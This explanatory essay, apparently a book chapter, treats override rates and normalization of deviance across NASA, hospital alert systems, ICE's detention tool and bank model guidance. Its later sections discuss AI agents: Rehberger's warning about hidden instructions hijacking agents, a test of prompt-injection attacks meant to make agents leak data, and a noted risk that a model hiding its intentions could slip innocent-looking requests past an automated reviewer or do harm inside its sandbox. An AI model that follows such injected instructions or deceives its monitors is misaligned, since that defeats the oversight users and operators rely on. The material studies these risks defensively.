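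People at the time also had reason for confidence, because each safe flight is evidence that the risk is not enormous. The mistake is to give that evidence too much weight. The 24 successful shuttle flights before Challenger's last were compatible with a 12 percent chance of disaster on each flight, according to the more exact version of the rule of three. The Bedford crew's 173 earlier takeoffs without a complete check were compatible with a 1.7 percent chance of a crash each time, a risk passengers would not accept. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette.

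Some departures from a rule are sensible, because the people who wrote it may have been too cautious or failed to foresee ordinary work. The same process of observing, analyzing and adjusting can produce a better rule or a dangerous one. Two questions help tell them apart before an accident. The first is whether anyone has explained why the departure is safe and made a testable prediction. NASA did this for the O-rings, but kept flying when the erosion far exceeded the prediction. The second is whether someone with the authority to change the rule has done so. Nobody had at Bedford, where the manual still required the check on the day of the crash.

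### Rehberger's warning about AI agents

In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. He warns of a gradual overreliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. He argues that companies let unreliable models take consequential actions, see that this usually goes well, and then reduce or drop human oversight, mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same title about the essay, asks whether anyone will care about hidden instructions that hijack an agent until they cause a loss that makes headlines.

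This argument by analogy fits best where Rehberger discusses the lack of attacks. If an agent completes 10,000 tasks without an incident, the rule of three puts the likely upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.03 percent. But that calculation assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones, and an attacker can wait until the agent has access to something valuable, then choose the input most likely to fool it. A clean record is therefore even weaker evidence of safety from attackers than it was of safety from O-ring erosion, where nobody was trying to cause a failure.

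The analogy also fits the earlier example of a software team whose saved rules gradually replaced its handbook. It fits less well when a company never had a written standard to breach. A company that gave an agent broad access on the first day may have been reckless without drifting.

A company can reduce human oversight without normalizing deviance. When Anthropic made automatic review the default, it changed the rule openly and published test results that others could challenge. NASA's managers had only two dozen flights to judge from, whereas an AI company can run thousands of tests with planted attacks without endangering anyone. A company that can run such tests but relies on its clean record instead has less excuse than NASA did.

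To show that a particular company had normalized deviance, a critic would need its original standard, a dated list of exceptions, and the company's reasons for accepting each one. The Challenger commission could get such records because it had the power to question witnesses and demand documents. Outsiders seldom have that access to an AI company, so Rehberger's argument is better treated as a reason to examine those records than as a finding about what they contain.

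## Finding the cause and choosing a remedy

An organization with its own records still has to work out why its override rate changed. A rise from 5 to 9 percent could mean that reviewers have become careless, the software has gotten worse, or only that somebody changed what the log counts. Each cause needs a different remedy. Retraining staff, for example, won't fix a logging error.

### Five checks, in order

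A sensible order is to check the logging first, then the system, the cases, the reviewers and finally the written rule. The early checks usually take little effort, and a fault in the log or the software can look like a change in people's behavior.

| Check | Evidence that this is the cause | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The rate jumped on the day of a software release, while a separate record, such as the payment system's, shows no change | A recount of the raw entries under the old definition gives the same rise |
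| System | Old cases produce different outputs when the auditor reruns them through the current version | The outputs are the same |
| Cases | The override rate within each type of case is flat, and only the mix has changed | The rate rose within each type |
| Reviewers | The change is concentrated in a few people, shifts or sites that handle similar cases | Everyone changed by a similar amount |
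| Rule | Reviewers with plenty of time, working separately, agree with one another and disagree with the rule | Given enough time, they reach the answer the rule requires |

Several causes can operate at once, so the auditor should check the whole list even after finding one. Suppose a benefits office goes from 50 overrides per 1,000 claims to 90. Ten of the extra 40 are corrected addresses, which a new form counts as overrides. The tool gives the same outputs on old claims as before, so it hasn't changed. Another 18 come from an increase in self-employed applicants, because officials have always overridden the tool more often on their claims. Of the remaining 12, 11 come from two officials who joined in March. A manager who had looked at the officials first might have blamed them for all 40.

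The system check deserves more time than it usually gets. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that faults in hospital alert software are widespread and often last a long time. Common causes include changed drug or test codes, software upgrades, and accidentally edited or disabled rules. Alerts that fail to appear are especially hard to notice. They also generate no overrides, so a broken alert can look like better compliance unless the auditor tracks how often each alert appears.

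### Angry comments at Partners HealthCare

Clinicians sometimes use the override log to report a system fault. At Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital network, a student researcher noticed that some override comments were furious, and a closer look showed that some of the alerts were wrong. *Cranky comments*, by Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, then tested whether such comments could be used to find faults systematically.

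One faulty alert concerned digoxin, a heart drug that is riskier when a patient's potassium is low. The alert was supposed to appear if potassium was below 3.0 or nobody had tested it in 90 days. It also appeared when the laboratory had entered a word, such as "hemolyzed", instead of a number. After Partners corrected the rule, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. Another alert, to which one clinician replied "you are stupid", recommended a beta blocker for patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug database listed carvedilol in a separate class.

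Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 alert rules fired at least once, and 120 of them received ten or more comments. Aaron read up to 50 comments on each of those 120 rules and checked the complaints against the patients' records and the rule's logic. A second researcher then reviewed the conclusions. They classified 62 rules as broken and 13 as working but in need of improvement. Together these 75 made up 26.6 percent of the 282 rules.

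The study counted a rule as broken if it had misfired even once, so some of the 62 may have worked almost all the time, and the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the alerts were wrong. But the study also left out the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, and some of those were probably faulty too.

Reading thousands of comments takes time, so Aaron and colleagues tried three ways of putting the likeliest faults at the top of the list:

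- **Comment frequency** ranked rules by the share of their alerts that received a comment.
- **The word list** contained words, phrases and punctuation that suggested annoyance. The researchers searched for comments that matched, added other telling words they found there, and dropped words that brought up too many irrelevant comments. A rule's score was the share of its comments that matched the list.
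- **The classifier** was a naive Bayes model, a simple statistical program. A person first labeled ten comments for each rule as worth investigating or not. The program learned how often each word and pair of adjacent words appeared in the two groups, then used those frequencies to decide which group a new comment more likely belonged to. A rule's score was the share of its comments that the program flagged.

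| Ranking method | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Chance of ranking a faulty rule above a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 12 or 13, on average | 50% |
| Comment frequency | 8 | 49% |
| Word list | 16 | 72% |
| Classifier | 17 | 74% |

The content of clinicians' comments was informative, unlike their frequency. The classifier was only slightly better than the word list and took much more work to build. Both might do worse at other hospitals, since Aaron and colleagues developed and tested them on comments from the same ones.

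Partners did not replace reading with either one. The 120 rules had received 36,369 comments, about 55 a day, averaging only 25 characters each. The network began sending its alert team a daily email with every comment from the previous 24 hours, highlighting the cranky ones. Reading these comments can reveal rules that have been broken since their first day, which a chart of alert volume would miss because the volume never changes.

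The method depends on clinicians writing useful comments. It would have worked poorly in the Riyadh hospitals that Alsaidan and colleagues studied, where most free-text entries were meaningless characters. Summaries can save time at hospitals with too many comments to read, but they can't recover reasons that clinicians didn't enter. *Why do users override alerts?* tested a language model as a summarizer on 3,919 comments about eight alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

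### A surge of overrides at Mayo Clinic

Unlike Partners, which began with complaints, Mayo Clinic began with totals. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted hospital staff between January and June 2023, excluding drug-interaction and drug-allergy warnings. Eleven of these alerts produced nearly half of all the overrides.

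Staff had overridden eight of the 11 alerts at a steady rate, averaging 95 percent. Mayo showed these eight to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff, who blamed regulatory requirements for four, poor design for three and overlapping work for one. The worst was a reminder to verify the medicines a patient had been taking at home, which staff overrode 299,523 times in six months. It could appear when a physician opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Overriding it was often sensible because the task was someone else's at that moment.

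The other three alerts had risen sharply. One warned that a patient wasn't under the right isolation precautions for an infection. It surged in April 2023 and came to account for almost 10 percent of overrides. The panel didn't recognize it, so Mayo set up two groups to investigate.

The technical group found no errors in the alert's logic and no changes to it during the study period, which made a system fault unlikely. The other group interviewed people at the site with the most overrides. They learned that around the time of the surge, Mayo had ended universal masking for COVID-19 and begun requiring masks only around high-risk patients. The alert had been for infection-control administrators, but someone had later changed it to interrupt nurses and doctors as well. Nurses at the site thought monitoring isolation wasn't their job. Many were new, and their patients and infection protocols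 were more complicated than those at other sites.

The end of masking is a good explanation for when the surge happened, but it doesn't explain why most of the overrides came from one location, since the policy changed across the organization. The nurses' inexperience and their view of the alert help explain the concentration at that location. Retraining them might have reduced the overrides without correcting the mistake of sending bedside nurses an alert meant for an administrator.

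Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing the alert only to infection-control administrators, without interrupting them. They didn't report how many overrides followed the redesign, so their explanation of the cause is better supported than their remedy. They also concluded that each alert needs a continuing owner in the department that uses it. Mayo had required a follow-up report soon after an alert's launch, but a policy change can make an alert useless after it has worked well for years.

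### Retiring and repairing alerts

When alerts are the problem, the obvious remedy is to remove or repair them. Vanderbilt tried this in 2020 with its Clickbusters program, in which staff reviewed a fifth of the hospital's rule-based alerts over two three-month rounds. VUMC News, the medical center's news service, reported that the changes cut weekly alerts by 71,227, or 15 percent. It called them all interruptive, but many must have been passive reminders, because only about 43,000 alerts a week were interrupting anyone before the program.

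Some of the findings were easy to act on. An earlier VUMC News article describes an alert that prompted anesthesiologists to give weight-loss counseling to patients who were unconscious in the operating room. Another alert directed staff to refer patients to a program that no longer existed.

Staff had been acting on 8 percent of alerts, and the hospital wanted to raise that to 30 percent. Removing alerts can't achieve this quickly. Even if staff had ignored every alert that Clickbusters removed, a 15 percent cut would raise the figure only to about 9.4 percent. To reach 30 percent by removing alerts alone, the hospital would have to remove about 73 of every 100 alerts without removing any that staff acted on.

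A high override rate isn't enough reason to remove an alert. Staff may override a warning 98 times in 100 and still avoid a fatal dose on one of the other two occasions. Before removing an alert, the auditor should review the cases in which staff heeded it. Some alerts also have to stay for legal reasons. About half of Mayo's interruptions involved regulatory or compliance requirements, though a hospital may meet such a requirement with a reminder that appears later or goes to a different person.

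### Expiry dates and second approvals

Standing exceptions need a different remedy, because they accumulate. The obvious one is an expiry date. There seems to be little direct evidence on how well expiry dates work, but simple arithmetic shows what the result depends on. If a team creates *N* exceptions a quarter, each lasting *T* quarters, and renews a share *r* of those that expire, the number in force eventually settles at

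*N* × *T* / (1 − *r*)

For the software team that creates 12 exceptions a quarter, a one-year term gives these totals:

| Share renewed | Exceptions eventually in force |
|---|---|
| None | 48 |
| 50% | 96 |
| 80% | 240 |
| 95% | 960 |

An expiry date is of little use if people renew nearly every exception. Making renewal slightly harder than letting an exception lapse would help, for instance by requiring the owner to name a recent task that needed it. The software could also propose a narrower replacement based on the commands that used the exception.

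Suspending an exception is weaker than ending it, because a suspended exception can return. According to Anthropic, the broad rules that auto mode suspends apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A developer who leaves auto mode to get past one block could therefore restore a forgotten rule that lets any Python program run.

A second approval makes most sense for exceptions that cover a wide range of actions, because these are few and each can do a lot of damage. It would have addressed one weakness at NASA, where the same project manager imposed the O-ring launch constraint and lifted it six times. But it only helps if the second person checks independently. If two people each catch 13.6 percent of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch about 25 percent. If the second person trusts the first, the catch rate stays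 at 13.6 percent.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is a discouraging example. Its officers use a risk tool that recommends whether to detain people facing deportation, and supervisors review the decisions. The DHS inspector general's report *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015) found that using the tool required at least two levels of review and could add several hours to processing each person. Supervisors who disagreed with the tool also had to explain why.

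Extra review didn't ensure good explanations. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* describes a later inspection covering fiscal years 2022 and 2023, when ICE released 11,754 people whom the tool had recommended detaining, about 3.5 percent of such recommendations. Inspectors sampled 266 of those records and found that 190 (71 percent) lacked a sufficient justification. Those releases may have been right, but a later reader couldn't tell from the record. An organization that introduces second approvals should count how often the second person rejects a request, and test that person with planted requests too.

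### Replacing routine prompts with automated review

If people face too many prompts to read, an automated reviewer can handle most of them. In the snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 would have required a person's approval under the old system. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and the other three requests reached the user. Across OpenAI's use, sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often.

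The effect on harm is harder to establish. Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. "Serious" meant a severity of 7 or more, but the gap also appeared at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

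These are percentages of *flagged* sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurred in each mode. Here are two invented sets of 100,000 sessions that would produce the same percentages:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

In this example, auto mode looks much safer among flagged sessions but has slightly more harmful sessions overall. Anthropic didn't report how many sessions its systems had flagged in each mode, so the real difference could equally be larger than its figures suggest. The comparison also included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and users chose their own modes. Assigning new users to a mode at random, then looking for harm in a random sample of all their sessions, would avoid most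 of these problems.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs provides a cleaner comparison for one kind of danger. It used 72 scenarios in which hidden instructions tried to make an agent do something harmful, such as leaking data, and ran each scenario ten times. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03 percent of attacks succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.83 percent with automated review. Full Access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference. With Anthropic's latest models, an average of 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded without the extra checks, and none succeeded in auto mode. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

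Neither company considers automated review sufficient for everything. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer sees only requests to leave the sandbox, so a model hiding its intentions could write an innocent-looking request or do harm inside the sandbox.

The change also creates a new log to read. OpenAI tracks how often its agents ask for permission, how often the automated reviewer refuses, and how often users override a refusal. If users start overriding most refusals, the old problem has returned, and the organization should run the same five checks on the reviewer.

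### Targets for override rates

Setting a minimum override rate to stop rubber-stamping can lower accuracy without making officials read the claims. Suppose the benefits office requires every official to override at least 5 percent of recommendations. An official who reads nothing can comply by overriding 50 claims in every 1,000 at random. Because the tool is right 95 percent of the time, only two or three of those overrides will correct a mistake, and 47 or 48 will create one. The official's accuracy falls from 95 to 90.5 percent, but because the override rate on the manager's chart has risen, the official appears to have started paying attention.

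A more cautious official would override claims where the change hardly matters. Either tactic may leave traces, such as overrides that cluster at the end of the month or repeat the same reason. The clearest sign would be if blind reviewers found few of the new overrides worth making.

A maximum rate, by contrast, discourages people from correcting errors, as the naviHealth staff's targets could have done. Vanderbilt's 30 percent goal is less risky because the team that designs the alerts can meet it by improving them. It would become a bad target if managers applied it to individual doctors, who could meet it by obeying useless warnings.

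An override rate works better as a reason to investigate than as a measure of performance. If the rate moves outside its expected range, someone should run the five checks, and nobody should be rewarded or punished for the rate itself.

### Retuning the immigration detention tool

An organization can also lower its override rate by changing the tool to agree with its users. This makes sense when the users are right, but it can turn an unwritten habit into an official recommendation, as happened with ICE's risk tool.

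Koulish and Evans (2022) explain that the tool was intended to curb detention by basing it on danger and the risk of flight. It scores a person on both, then recommends detention or release, or leaves the decision to a supervisor. Early versions could also recommend detention with the option of bond. For *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained the scoring rules and internal guidance after a lawsuit. They report that supervisors overrode the tool 25 percent of the time in February 2013. ICE had told staff that the tool didn't replace local bond policies, and some field offices automatically detained anyone arrested for drunk driving.

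In January 2014 ICE changed the scoring. A memo to field offices explained that this would bring the tool closer to the decisions staff were already making and reduce the number of overrides. One change lowered the highest score that counted as a low risk to public safety from 4 to 3. Here is how that affected someone with two recent traffic offenses and a low risk of flight:

| | Before January 2014 | After January 2014 |
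|---|---|---|
| Public safety score | 4 | 4 |
| Risk level | Low | Medium |
| Recommendation | Release | Supervisor decides |
| If the supervisor detains the person | An override, with a written reason | No override, and no reason required |

The person, the offenses and the supervisor's decision are the same in both columns, but the override has disappeared from the log. Evans and Koulish found that ICE based such changes on supervisors' past decisions, not on evidence that people with low scores had been released and committed new crimes.

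ICE told the inspector general that its changes had cut the override rate from 21.9 percent to 7.6 percent. The first figure understated disagreement because it included 41,971 cases in which the tool made no recommendation. Supervisors had overridden about 27 percent of the recommendations the tool did make. Moving more people into this "supervisor decides" category would lower the official rate even if nobody's judgment changed.

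Some of the retuning was reasonable. The biggest cause of early overrides was expedited removal, a fast deportation process that generally requires detention. The tool recommended detention with the option of bond in these cases, and supervisors kept correcting it. In 2013, ICE changed the tool to recommend detention without bond for them. The 2014 changes also made the tool's recommendations more lenient for some people with strong community ties and no criminal record.

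ICE could cite the law to justify the expedited-removal correction, but it had only supervisors' habits to support a higher risk rating for two traffic offenses. DHS OIG objected that ICE measured whether the tool matched what officers would have done anyway. ICE wasn't tracking how often people the tool recommended for release later absconded. ICE replied that the tool's main goals were consistency and transparency, and that some overrides were desirable.

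Once a habit is built into a tool, the tool can spread it. In 2017 ICE removed the tool's release recommendation. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the suddenness of this change to measure its effect and found that it cut releases from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent. Officers followed the tool's detention recommendations only slightly less often than before, so an auditor who looked only at that rate would have missed the drop in releases. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice.

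An organization can guard against this by running the old version silently alongside the new one and calculating the override rate under both. If decisions disagree with the old version as often as before, the retuning has changed the logged override rate without changing how people decide. The organization should also require evidence from outside the log, such as outcomes, a blind review or a change in the law, before it treats past overrides as correct.

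### What US bank supervisors require

US lenders use statistical models to decide who gets credit, and loan officers sometimes override them. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) treated overrides as a sign that a model had limitations or wasn't working as intended. They advised banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden decisions turned out. They said a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, often meant the model needed revision.

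ICE's approach did not include the recommended tracking of results. Suppose loan officers approve 300 applicants whom a model would have rejected, and 3 percent of them default. If 6 percent of the borrowers whom the model barely accepted also default, the officers probably know something that the model doesn't account for, and the bank should find out what it is. But if 12 percent of the borrowers whom the officers approved default, retuning the model to match the officers' decisions would build their mistakes into it. As with jailed defendants, outcomes are missing for applicants whom officers rejected against the model's recommendation.

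On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance. The new guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), notes that the agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models. Another law firm, Davis Polk, describes the new approach as more principles-based.

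The replacement doesn't cover generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving," according to an OCC statement quoted in American Banker. A bank that uses an AI agent to assess loan files or change its software won't find rules for the agent's override log in the replacement. It could still apply the 2011 test by checking whether the actions its staff blocked were dangerous and whether those they approved caused any harm.
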